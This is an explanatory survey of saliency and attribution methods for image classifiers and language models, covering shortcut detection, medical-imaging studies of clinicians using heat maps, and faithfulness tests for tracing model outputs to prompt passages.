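Some shortcuts are spread over the image or invisible to people, so looking at more maps won't help. For example, networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, and doctors generally can't say how. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for such cases called OSCAR. It compares the suspect model, a baseline trained for the same task on balanced data, and a model trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as sex.

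1. Make a Grad-CAM map of every test image with each model.
2. Divide all maps into the same regions and rank the regions within each map.
3. Take each region's median rank over the dataset, which gives one ranking per model.
4. Use linear regression to remove from the other two rankings whatever the baseline's ranking predicts.
5. Correlate what is left, e_suspect and e_attribute.

A high correlation means that the suspect model departs from the baseline toward the regions that reveal the attribute. In one experiment on recognizing blond hair, the 10,000 training faces included only 25 blond men and 25 women who weren't blond. The correlation was between 0.85 and 0.97, depending on the network and the regions, but became negative when 40 percent of the training images were exceptions of this kind. In an experiment on detecting fluid around the lungs in chest radiographs, with sex as the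 attribute, the correlation fell from between 0.76 and 0.92 to around zero.

The test needs a suspected attribute with labels, two extra trained models, and images aligned so that a given region shows the same thing in each. A developer who has the labels can also compute accuracy separately for each group. On a balanced test set, one of the hair classifiers was right for only 21 percent of its worst group, which reveals the problem without any maps. The maps add information about where the shortcut lies, but two models can use the same region for different reasons, so a high correlation is not proof.

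Achara and colleagues tested whether the locations mattered by weakening the suspicious regions inside the network and strengthening the others. For that hair classifier, accuracy on the worst group rose from 21 to 75 percent, while shuffled versions of the same weights left it at 21 percent on average, which is good evidence that the locations mattered. On chest radiographs, the same repair raised worst-group accuracy from 26 to 30 percent in one network and lowered it from 35 to 33 percent in another, perhaps because the relevant regions differ from patient to patient.

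They also found that a simple classifier could predict a person's gender from the internal features of the balanced hair model almost as well as from those of the biased one. A network can contain information that does not affect its output, so finding gender in the features does not confirm that the model uses it as a shortcut.

Averaging over a dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. Achara and colleagues suggest combining OSCAR with methods that search for groups of images on which a model does unusually badly. The clustering that exposed the copyright tags in the horse images is a related way to find such groups, and it doesn't require anyone to name a suspected attribute first.

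### Editing the image

Image generators now offer a more direct test for a suspected shortcut that a developer can describe in words. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combines two existing models to add a named finding to a real chest radiograph, and is designed to leave the rest of the image unchanged. An edit takes less than two seconds on a consumer graphics card. RoentMod needed no training of its own, unlike the networks that DeGrave and colleagues used to alter COVID-19 radiographs.

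The researchers took radiographs with no reported findings, added one finding at a time, and recorded how four published models' predictions for all the other findings changed. Predictions shifted in all four models, and in Ark+, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. The models seem to have learned that a patient with one finding probably has others.

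The edits have flaws that affect this conclusion. Two radiology readers judged 93 percent of 800 edited images realistic, although they saw no real images for comparison. The six findings selected for the main tests appeared in 89 to 99 percent of the images that should have had them. But an unrequested enlarged heart also appeared in 35 to 50 percent of images for most findings, and in 92 percent when the request was for fluid in the lungs. A model that predicts an enlarged heart in these images may be correct. The shifts for findings that the tool rarely adds by accident are better evidence, and a developer should have someone check a sample of the edits before concluding that the model is at fault.

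Cooke and colleagues also trained a model on real and edited images together. It was less prone to these shortcuts and usually more accurate than a comparable model trained on real images alone. But it had a new, smaller bug. It tended to miss a second finding when one was already present, because every edited training image had been given only one.

### Checking a repair

The clothing experiments by Dembinsky and colleagues show that checking whether new maps look better after a repair isn't enough to judge the repair. Besides the coloured square, they planted shortcuts in the background photographs and in a colour cast over the whole image. They then compared repairs that train on the maps with repairs that change the training images.

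Penalizing importance outside the clothing, or rewarding maps that match its outline, raised the share of importance on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. But accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer matched the label rose by at most 1.6 points on average. Training on additional images that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points and more clearly changed what the network relied on, but it improved the maps less.

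Training on the maps teaches the network to produce a certain gradient, and the network can apparently learn this while still relying mostly on the shortcut. The improvement was clearest in gradient maps and their close relatives and weaker with occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which is a warning sign. A developer who has trained on one kind of map should therefore at least check the result with a very different kind.

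Accuracy on ordinary test data can mislead in the opposite direction, because a network that has stopped using the shortcut may score lower than before if the shortcut still works there. It is better to measure accuracy on the object alone and on the shortcut alone, before and after the repair, and on images where the shortcut is random. This is harder for a colour cast because no mask can separate it from the object. None of the repairs worked reliably against a colour cast.

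### Matching the test to the bug

| Bug | Is a cheap map adequate? | What confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible shortcut that the developer suspects | For a first look, if the image contains the signal and the map explains the class linked to it | Add or remove the signal in many images and count the changed predictions |
| Visible shortcut that nobody suspects | Sometimes, if someone looks at images that contain it | Cluster the maps to find a candidate, then edit images as above |
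| Blur, colour cast or another signal spread over the image | No | Apply the signal to other images, or test on data where it is random |
| Reliance on an attribute such as sex | Rarely from single maps; a dataset summary can suggest where | Accuracy for each group on balanced data |
| Wrong training labels | No | Recheck labels, starting with the examples that most influence their own error |
| Reset weights | Unnecessary, and some methods barely react | Accuracy on a small labeled set, or a comparison with the saved weights |
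| Unfamiliar inputs | No, since the maps can look normal | A detector for unusual inputs, and accuracy on labeled examples from the new source |
| Shortcut that remains after a repair | No, especially if the repair trained on maps | Accuracy on the object alone, on the shortcut alone and with the shortcut random |

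## Judging single predictions by their maps

Some developers show a saliency map beside every prediction so users can catch the model's mistakes. For example, *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* advised radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable if its heat map focused beyond the edges of the tumor. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that clinics using AI to read chest X-rays already rely on maps for quality assurance.

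Judging a single prediction by its map is harder than finding a shortcut that a model uses across a dataset. The copyright tag in the horse photographs appeared in many maps, so a few misleading ones didn't matter, and the researchers could confirm the shortcut by editing photographs. A radiologist with one patient has only one map and usually can't edit the image and rerun the model.

The map also has to look different when the model is wrong, and faithfulness doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a classifier mistakes a harmless shadow in the lung for a tumor. A faithful map marks the shadow, and because a tumor might appear there, the map looks like one for a correct prediction.

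Claims that wrong predictions have visibly wrong maps can rest on very little evidence. *TrustNet*, a paper on detecting strokes in brain scans, describes misplaced highlights in the maps for wrong predictions based on six images.

### A test at three sites

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, ran a much larger test. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on chest radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the US. They tested both on 21,834 other radiographs from the same hospital, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. For each radiograph, each model predicted whether up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, were present, for a total of 303,768 predictions per model.

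A flag is a model's prediction that a finding is present. Between 47 and 66 percent of the flags were wrong, depending on the model and the site, so there were many errors to catch.

To score thousands of maps automatically, the researchers measured how much of each map lay in the chest. They call this anatomical enrichment:

- E = (share of the attribution inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the chest region covers)

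If the chest covers half of the image and contains 80 percent of the attribution, E is 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image has an E of 1. Dividing by the chest's share of the image matters because hospitals frame the chest differently.

If sensible maps accompanied correct decisions, correct flags would have higher enrichment than wrong ones. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The "change" rows show the effect of adding enrichment to an error detector fitted at the NIH, which already used the decision margin and the agreement between predictions for the radiograph and its mirror image.

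| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, enrichment alone | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| DenseNet-121, decision margin alone | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| DenseNet-121, change from adding enrichment | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |
| ViT-B/16, enrichment alone | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| ViT-B/16, change from adding enrichment | +0.000 | +0.005 | +0.002 |

Enrichment detected errors at close to chance everywhere except for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, where the margin still did better. The confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 from adding enrichment to the margin, for either model at any site. The margin is only a modest error detector, but it comes with the prediction and needs no extra computation. In Hanoi, keeping the half of DenseNet-121's flags with the largest margins lowered the share of wrong flags from 57 to 42 percent, compared with 50 percent when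 keeping the half with the highest enrichment.

For DenseNet-121, the relation between enrichment and correctness also reversed between the NIH and Hanoi. At the NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong than other flags with similar margins and agreement, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with concentrated maps were more often right, and the detector got worse.

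"Reversed" is a strong word for a change from a very weak negative relation to a moderate positive one. Much of the change probably comes from differences in which findings the model flagged at each hospital. Suppose that flags for an enlarged heart always have concentrated maps, and are usually right at one hospital and usually wrong at another. Concentrated maps would then go with correct flags at the first hospital and wrong flags at the second, even if the maps couldn't help anyone tell a correct enlarged-heart flag from a wrong one. When Chapagai and colleagues looked at one finding at a time, DenseNet-121's enrichment had a median score of 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

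More computation didn't solve the problem. The table uses Grad-CAM, but the researchers also tried LIME, with 1,000 altered copies of the image per explanation, and a gradient-based version of SHAP, with 100 samples. On subsets of the radiographs, both methods followed the same pattern for DenseNet-121, scoring at or below chance at the NIH and above chance in Hanoi. For the transformer, both scored between 0.47 and 0.54 at every site. The Grad-CAM maps of both models had passed the randomization check.

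The maps were also worse than radiologists at locating findings. Experts outlined the areas of 520 findings at Stanford. The brightest point of DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM map fell inside the outlined area 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 38.1 percent for the transformer's map. Radiologists who marked the most representative point hit the area 88.8 percent of the time. The maps' accuracy varied widely by finding. DenseNet-121's maps hit an enlarged heart 96 percent of the time at the NIH, but a thickened lung lining only 5 percent of the time in Hanoi.

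Enrichment carried information about findings the models missed. For DenseNet-121, a missed finding tended to have a more concentrated map than a correct "not present", probably because the network had found real evidence that fell just short of the threshold. The margin already mostly captures such near misses. When the researchers refitted the detector with labeled cases from the new site, adding enrichment improved the detection of missed findings by 0.02 to 0.05 in three of the four combinations of model and outside site. They think a hospital with labeled cases should first use them to adjust the model's thresholds. With the NIH threshold, DenseNet-121 caught less than 1 percent of cases of fluid in the lungs at Stanford, down from 42 percent at the NIH, although it still ranked patients with the condition well above those without it.

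Enrichment is a crude summary because it gives full credit to a map that highlights the wrong lung. A radiologist might also notice things that a single number leaves out. Chapagai and colleagues did not test readers, so their results show that this automatic check fails but leave open whether other uses of the maps would.

### Why the map adds so little to the score

For many image classifiers, including DenseNet-121, a short calculation shows how closely a Grad-CAM map is tied to the score it explains. The last convolutional layer produces feature maps A_k(u, v) on a grid of H × W positions. Global average pooling replaces each feature map with its average, and a linear layer with weights w_kc and a constant b_c turns the averages into the score for class c:

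- z_c = b_c + Σ_k w_kc × (1/HW) × Σ_uv A_k(u, v)

The derivative of z_c with respect to A_k(u, v) is w_kc / HW at every position. Grad-CAM averages these derivatives to get its weights, so each weight is also w_kc / HW, and nobody needs a backward pass to compute it. Apart from the constant factor 1/HW, the map is the positive part of

- M_c(u, v) = Σ_k w_kc A_k(u, v)

which is called the class activation map. Adding it up over all positions gives

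- Σ_uv M_c(u, v) = Σ_k w_kc Σ_uv A_k(u, v) = HW × (z_c − b_c)

The average of the class activation map is therefore the class score minus a constant, as Zhou, Khosla and others noted when they introduced the map in 2016.

If a map has four cells with values 9, 1, 0 and −2, and the constant is −1, the average is 2 and the score is 1. Moving the 9 to another cell changes the map but not the score. The map shows how the evidence behind the score is spread over the image, but it comes from the same features and weights as the score, so it is not independent evidence for the prediction.

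Among flagged findings, enrichment was almost uncorrelated with the margin, so the location of the evidence could have added information to the score. It didn't help identify wrong flags, because their evidence lay in the chest just as often as the evidence for correct ones. DenseNet-121's median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong flags. Fewer than 3 percent of its flags had a map less concentrated on the chest than an even spread, so a warning for maps that miss the chest would rarely appear.

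The identity doesn't apply to the transformer, because it has no pooling layer of this kind, but enrichment was still no better at detecting the transformer's errors.

### People deciding with maps

A person might use a map better than a formula does. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this with 320 online participants. Each participant saw photographs with a classifier's label and confidence, and had to say whether the label was correct. Some got nothing else. Others also got one of these aids:

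- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the label
- a map from a program that marks the most eye-catching object and never looks at the classifier
- the three most similar training photographs with the predicted label

The classifier labeled a third of the photographs correctly and made ordinary mistakes on another third. The researchers had slightly altered the rest to fool it. The table shows how often participants judged the label correctly, in percent.

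| Aid | Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Similar training photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Grad-CAM did no better than a map unrelated to the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues explain that heat maps often highlight the main object whether the label is right or wrong. Similar photographs gave participants a basis for comparison. If the classifier called a bird a lorikeet, they could see that it lacked the blue and orange pattern of real lorikeets. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either similar photographs or Extremal Perturbation than with the confidence score alone, perhaps because most people cannot tell similar breeds apart and took any explanation as a reason to agree with the classifier.

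The study also found some evidence for maps. When the researchers excluded the altered photographs and weighted the rest by how often such cases occur in the full ImageNet test set, participants with only the confidence score were right 84.8 percent of the time, and those with heat maps up to 88.8 percent. But the unrelated map also helped, so part of the benefit may have come from pointing people to the object rather than from revealing the classifier's reasons.

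How well a map located the object was a poor guide to participants' accuracy, with a correlation of at most 0.22. Eleven machine-learning researchers who repeated the task did better with similar photographs (77 percent) than with Grad-CAM (68 percent), but the group was too small to support firm conclusions.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomized study that Sarah Jabbour and others published in 2023. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants real cases of patients with breathing failure and asked for the likely cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73 percent of the time. The clinicians then saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model for some patients and from a deliberately biased one for others. One biased model gave anyone aged 80 or over a high probability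 of pneumonia. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

| Change in accuracy from baseline, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the maps made a statistically insignificant difference of about 2 points. The confidence interval runs from 3 points worse to 7 points better, so the maps may have helped somewhat, but they clearly did not undo the harm the biased model caused.

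The biased model's errors should have been easy to spot from its maps, which highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. In one published example, the bright areas were plainly outside the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in that patient, who did not have it. Many people accepted the model's wrong predictions even though the maps looked wrong, unlike those in the chest-radiograph study, where maps of wrong predictions mostly looked right.

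One reason may be that the participants didn't know what to look for. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67 percent of them were unaware that a model could be systematically biased, and that the researchers thought more training with the explanations might help.

Another reason is that a prediction can strongly influence even an expert. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced readers and from 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced. The experiment didn't involve maps, but it gives an idea of how strong an influence a map would have to counteract.

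In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) deliberately used a weak model that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations of arms and hands. Ninety-four radiographers and students saw each image, then a Grad-CAM map, and later the model's diagnosis. The feedback generally improved their accuracy, but not when the model was wrong, which is when a warning would have been most useful.

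Bad maps can also make people distrust a model that works. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) built a classifier that recognized a muscle disease in MRI scans with about 95 percent accuracy. They showed seven radiologists five of its maps, chosen to range from good to poor agreement with an expert's outlines. The radiologists called some maps "fairly useful", but more often complained that the maps were "too generic" or marked areas outside the muscle. Five said they distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust.

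They had good reason to doubt the maps, because blurring the highest-ranked parts of a scan changed the classifier's output no more, on average, than blurring the lowest-ranked parts. But this is weak evidence about whether the diagnoses were right, and five maps are a poor basis for judging a model either way.

Some studies report clearer benefits, though their designs are weaker. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 percent when they read the same 912 images again with Grad-CAM maps. A second reading might have improved their accuracy even without the maps. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found that experts given explanations based on named concepts did better when they also got saliency maps (81.7 percent against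 75), but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Maps were more often linked to better opinions of the system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations that used examples or named concepts were associated with improvements in both.

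### The false-reassurance argument

Marzyeh Ghassemi and others argued in 2021 that explanations made after training can give false reassurance about individual patients. According to the summary in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), which then responds to the argument, explanations may be useful for studying a model in general, but users often cannot tell whether the explanation for a single patient is sensible, so they rely on unjustified intuition. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes a similar criticism by Babic and colleagues, who call what users gain from such explanations "ersatz understanding".

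Cinà and colleagues largely accept the argument when the inputs are images. If a map highlights a kidney, the viewer recognizes it but can't tell whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. They think the argument is weaker when each input has a clear meaning. If an explanation singles out a patient's blood sugar and body mass index, a clinician can consider whether those values support the prediction.

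A similar difference may explain why *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) got good results with visual explanations. Its model answers questions about documents and shows where it found the answer. Participants could reliably tell correct answers from wrong ones, and often recovered the correct answer from the explanation alone. They could read the highlighted text, whereas someone who sees a bright patch on a lung still has to diagnose it. The model was also built to produce explanations, so the result doesn't carry over directly to maps made after training.

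Cinà and colleagues have two further replies. One is that clinicians already weigh conflicting evidence, such as a scan that suggests an infection and a blood test that doesn't, and can treat an explanation as one more piece. That works only if they know how much weight to give it. The maps in the chest-radiograph study deserved almost no weight once clinicians had the model's confidence.

They reply more convincingly that a user who notices an odd explanation can report it, and the developer can then check whether the model has a wider problem. A radiologist who keeps seeing maps that highlight the shoulders might expose a shortcut this way, even if the maps didn't help with any particular patient. None of the clinician studies described here measured how often users report such maps. A hospital that relies on these reports would have to tell users what a suspicious map looks like and that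 a normal-looking one doesn't mean the prediction is right.

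## Tracing the output of language models to their input

A large language model writes its answer one token at a time, basing each token on the prompt and everything it has written so far. A 200-token answer therefore consists of 200 predictions, each with its own saliency map. A reader can check highlighted words more easily than a bright patch on a lung scan, but a long answer has many maps to check.

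Developers usually want to know which part of a prompt led to a particular output. For example, a support chatbot might tell a customer that refunds take 60 days when the current policy says 30, and the developer wants to find out which of the ten documents in the prompt led to that claim. If a prompt contains two conflicting instructions, they may want to know which one the model followed.

### What changes when the output is text

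The developer first has to choose which tokens to explain. In the refund claim, the interesting token is "60", since the words around it mostly follow from grammar. To explain a whole sentence, the developer can add up the log-probabilities of its tokens and differentiate the sum in a single backward pass. An input word that makes one token more likely and another less likely may then score close to zero.

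Long prompts make removal tests slow. Removing the tokens of a 10,000-token prompt one at a time takes 10,000 forward passes, while a gradient explanation takes one gradient pass for a prompt of any length. Removal can also damage the text. Deleting "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, and deleting most other words makes the sentence unnatural.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid gaps by averaging over everything that could have stood in the token's place. If r is the response, the score of a prompt token is

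- log [ P(r | prompt) / Σ_t P(r | prompt with t in that place) × P(t | rest of the prompt) ]

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary and gives more weight to likely replacements. This keeps the prompt at its full length and puts most of the weight on sensible sentences. However, computing the full sum requires a model run for every possible replacement, and vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens. The study covers eight models but only seven prompts.

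A model can also copy from its own answer. If the chatbot mentions the 60 days twice, the second mention may depend mostly on the first and hardly at all on the document. Most methods explain a passage by adding up its tokens' direct links to the prompt, which leaves out the document's indirect influence through the first mention.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace the prompt's influence on each part of the output through the text the model generated earlier. Suppose a prompt says that there are 3 boxes, that each holds 4 apples, and that half of the apples are red. The model writes "There are 12 apples" and then "So 6 are red". The 12 depends equally on the first two facts, while the 6 depends 70 percent on the sentence about 12 apples and 30 percent on the third fact. A map of the 6's direct dependence on the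 prompt marks only the third fact. Tracing the 70 percent back through the 12 splits it equally between the first two facts, so the three facts receive 35, 35 and 30 percent.

For a longer answer, let A be the table of direct influences, with every negative value set to zero and the influences on each generated token scaled to add up to 1. The total influence is

- A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Walker and Ewetz removed prompt sentences in order of importance and measured how fast the probability of the original answer fell. Tracing influence back beat plain addition in every comparison, whichever attribution method supplied the direct influences. The average improvement was 16 percent on arithmetic problems and 11 percent on two other datasets. Setting negative values to zero has a drawback for debugging, because the result can't show that a sentence made the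 answer less likely.

### Seconds per map and what they buy

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compares fast and slow attribution methods on language models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The tests use film reviews from IMDb, single sentences from reviews, yes-or-no reading questions and two text-generation tasks.

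Their masking test uses the scores as probabilities. It keeps each token with a probability equal to its score and otherwise sets the token's embedding to zero. It then measures how far the model's distribution over the next token has moved from the original, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If D is this distance and D₀ is the distance when every embedding is zero, then

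- soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

A value of 1 means that the kept tokens reproduce the original output. The soft comprehensiveness test instead tends to remove the high-scoring tokens and reports D / D₀, so a high value is again good.

An earlier version of this test rewarded methods simply for giving high scores. On the film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, the plain gradient kept 21, and Value Zeroing, a method described below, kept 8. Random scores beat the gradient on soft sufficiency, 0.132 to 0.087, because they kept more of the review.

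Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the tokens. For example, α = 2 turns scores of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.81 and 0.01, which lowers their average from 0.5 to 0.41. They repeat the test for shares from 5 to 95 percent, with 15 random draws each, and report the area under the curve.

The table gives each method's time per film review on the 8-billion-parameter model and its corrected soft sufficiency. Value Zeroing blanks out the internal representation of one token at a time and measures the effect. ReAGent replaces tokens with suggestions from a second language model. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention weights.

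| Method | Seconds (8B) | Average of five datasets (8B) | IMDb only (70B) | Average of five datasets (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.493 | 0.735 | 0.619 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.32 | 0.487 | 0.715 | 0.593 |
| Plain gradient | 0.63 | 0.500 | 0.704 | 0.603 |
| Integrated Gradients (16 steps) | 6.45 | 0.504 | 0.745 | 0.601 |
| ReAGent | 17.5 | 0.459 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Value Zeroing | 45.2 | 0.495 | 0.721 | 0.593 |
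| Random | – | 0.427 | 0.707 | 0.510 |

On IMDb with the larger model, the plain gradient scored slightly below random. The result gives no reason to trust the gradient there, though the gap of 0.003 is too small to show that it is worse than guessing. Value Zeroing, which took about 70 times as long as the gradient on the smaller model, scored a little above random and below both attention and Integrated Gradients. Over all five datasets, the gradient scored clearly above random on both models and slightly above Value Zeroing.

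The slow method, Value Zeroing, did better on a different test, in which Huang and Chan deleted words outright in order of importance. On average, deleting words in the order it gave changed the smaller model's answers the most, with a score of 0.286, compared with 0.246 for the plain gradient and 0.231 for random deletion.

Grad-ELLM had the best average soft comprehensiveness on both models, but its lead on the smaller model came entirely from the reading questions, where this measure rose above 2. On the other four datasets, attention and Value Zeroing averaged 0.57 and Grad-ELLM 0.55. Huang and Chan also gave Grad-ELLM an advantage by using the same scores to choose how many layers it uses for each dataset and model.

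The methods generally beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the text. So the maps may separate the more useful half of a review from the less useful half but miss the few words that determine the answer, which are usually what a developer hopes to see.

### How removing words changes the verdict

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, test small sets of words directly. Their test keeps the 20 percent of tokens that a map ranks highest, removes the rest, and computes how much of the original score survives:

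- retention = (score with the kept tokens − score with an empty text) / (score with the full text − score with an empty text)

It then does the same with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the map's tokens beat. Basu and Chakraborty call a map faithful if its win rate is above 60 percent and worse than random if it is below 50 percent.

They run the test with more than one way of removing words. Deletion removes the tokens and closes the gaps, while infilling replaces them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, excluding words that would reveal a label. In one example, a model scores "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" 0.78 for positive sentiment and an empty text 0.50, and the map highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive".

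| | Deletion | Infilling |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | "gorgeous seductive" | "gorgeous a seductive an" |
| Score | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Retention | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Win rate | 92% | 68% |

Deletion leaves a two-word text that contains only praise, while infilling keeps the length but adds words that dilute the praise. Both texts are unlike the training data, but in different ways.

Deletion and infilling can lead to opposite conclusions about the same saliency method. Basu and Chakraborty tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks. For Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention maps had a win rate of 86 percent with deletion and 43 percent with infilling. On long film reviews, the same model's attention maps had a higher win rate with infilling (92 percent) than with deletion (71 percent), perhaps because deleting four-fifths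 of a review leaves little coherent text. Replacing words with a special "unknown" token was worse still, and in a small trial with GPT-2, an older model, it gave attention maps a win rate of 13 percent, compared with 60 percent for deletion.

In five of 28 comparisons of attention maps, switching between deletion and infilling moved the result across the 55 percent threshold that separates weak evidence of faithfulness from none. Even a small change can do this, so the size of the change is more informative than whether the result crossed the threshold.

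With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and map type did worse than random, and most of these used gradients. Gradient scores were often highest for words like "a" at the start of a sentence. But several of the 18 had win rates between 45 and 50 percent, so it is more accurate to call them no better than random. Basu and Chakraborty kept only a fifth of the tokens, which is too few for most maps to beat random scores, so their results fit Huang and Chan's.

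The wording of the prompt also matters. For GPT-2 on short reviews, the win rate of attention maps ranged from 43 to 73 percent across five wordings of the same classification request. A method that passes the test with one prompt may fail after someone edits the prompt.

Basu and Chakraborty also applied the test to written reasoning, removing whole steps from the reasoning of ten models. They compared the win rates with ERASER's raw comprehensiveness scores, which have no random control. The two measures led to opposite conclusions in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of these only the raw score was favourable. On one set of common-sense questions, removing almost any step damaged the answer. The supposedly important steps therefore got a raw score of 0.95, even though removing them did more damage than removing random steps only 19 percent of the time.

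The random sets increase computation about fiftyfold. This is practical for a small model, where 500 texts take roughly 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card. Basu and Chakraborty have not tried their token-level test on models with 70 billion parameters or more.

### Removing whole passages

For the refund question, the developer can test whole documents instead of scoring every word. Removing a whole document leaves the rest of the prompt readable, and there are only ten to test. Each test takes one forward pass, because the model can score all the tokens of an existing answer at once.

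As in the OR model, removing documents one at a time fails if two of them mention 60 days. *ContextCite* (2024) removes several at once. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes the procedure as follows:

1. Draw a random list of passages to keep and remove the others.
2. Run the model and record the probability p of the original answer, converted to log(p / (1 − p)).
3. Repeat with new random lists.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the recorded values from which passages were present. The weight of each passage is its score.

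The conversion in step 2 matters because a linear formula can predict values below 0 or above 1, which no probability can take. The fit uses the Lasso, a form of regression that sets small weights to exactly zero. If the answer depends on only a few passages, the Lasso works with fewer runs than there are passages. To check whether answers depend on only a few, *ContextCite* took sentences written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and counted a source as relevant if removing it alone changed the sentence's probability by a factor of at least two.

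If two documents both say 60 days, each random list has a good chance of leaving out one of them, so both get a positive weight. But the linear fit, like Integrated Gradients, doesn't distinguish OR from AND. If each input is kept half of the time, each gets a weight of 0.5 in both the OR model and the AND model. To check whether one document is enough, the developer has to run the model with that document alone.

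Successors to *ContextCite* reduce the computation further. *AttriBoT* estimates the effect of removing each passage alone. One method is to remove large blocks first, then test the passages only within the blocks that matter. Another is to run the tests on a smaller model and use the results to infer the large model's behaviour, although smaller models gave scores less faithful to the large one.

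A language model has many attention heads, each of which computes its own weights over the earlier tokens, and some heads' weights indicate a token's influence on the answer better than others. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses removal tests on training examples to learn how much to rely on each head. For a new answer, the method only has to combine attention weights that the model has already computed.

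For a prompt with 100 passages, the numbers of model runs are roughly these:

| Method | Forward passes per answer |
|---|---|
| Remove each passage alone | 101, including the full prompt |
| Remove 10 blocks of 10, then look inside one | 21 |
| Random removal with a linear fit | 32 or more |
| Learned attention weights | Less than 1, after training |

The learned method matched linear fits that used 32 or more passes, and it beat a gradient baseline. Training it is worthwhile for a team that will explain thousands of answers from one model. For a single puzzling answer with ten documents, removing the documents directly is simpler and requires less trust in the method.

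The same tests work for conflicting instructions. If the prompt asks for French in one place and English in another, removing each request in turn shows which one the reply depends on. If neither removal has an effect, the model may be following something else, such as the language of the user's question. All these tests measure how likely the original answer remains. To learn what the model would have written without a document, the developer has to remove the document and generate a new answer.

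### Finding the region behind a wrong answer

When a language model also takes images, a wrong answer may come from the image, the question, or word patterns learned in training. For example, a model may add "leaves" after "banana tree" without using the image. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo et al., 2025) uses EAGLE, a greedy search over image regions, to explain chosen words in the output. EAGLE also records each word's probability as it adds regions. If the probability hardly changes, the word probably came from the text.

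These results are for captions written by Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters. LLaVA-CAM uses gradients much as Grad-CAM does, and IGOS++ uses them to optimize a mask.

| Method | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) | Memory | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.561 | 0.546 | 47 GB | 22 |
| IGOS++ | 0.560 | 0.507 | 97 GB | 63 |
| EAGLE | 0.701 | 0.460 | 18 GB | 436 |

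LLaVA-CAM's insertion area was barely larger than its deletion area, so its ranking was hardly better than random. EAGLE did much better but took 7 to 20 times as long. It also needed far less memory, because it doesn't store intermediate values for a backward pass, so a developer with one ordinary graphics card may be able to run EAGLE but not the faster methods.

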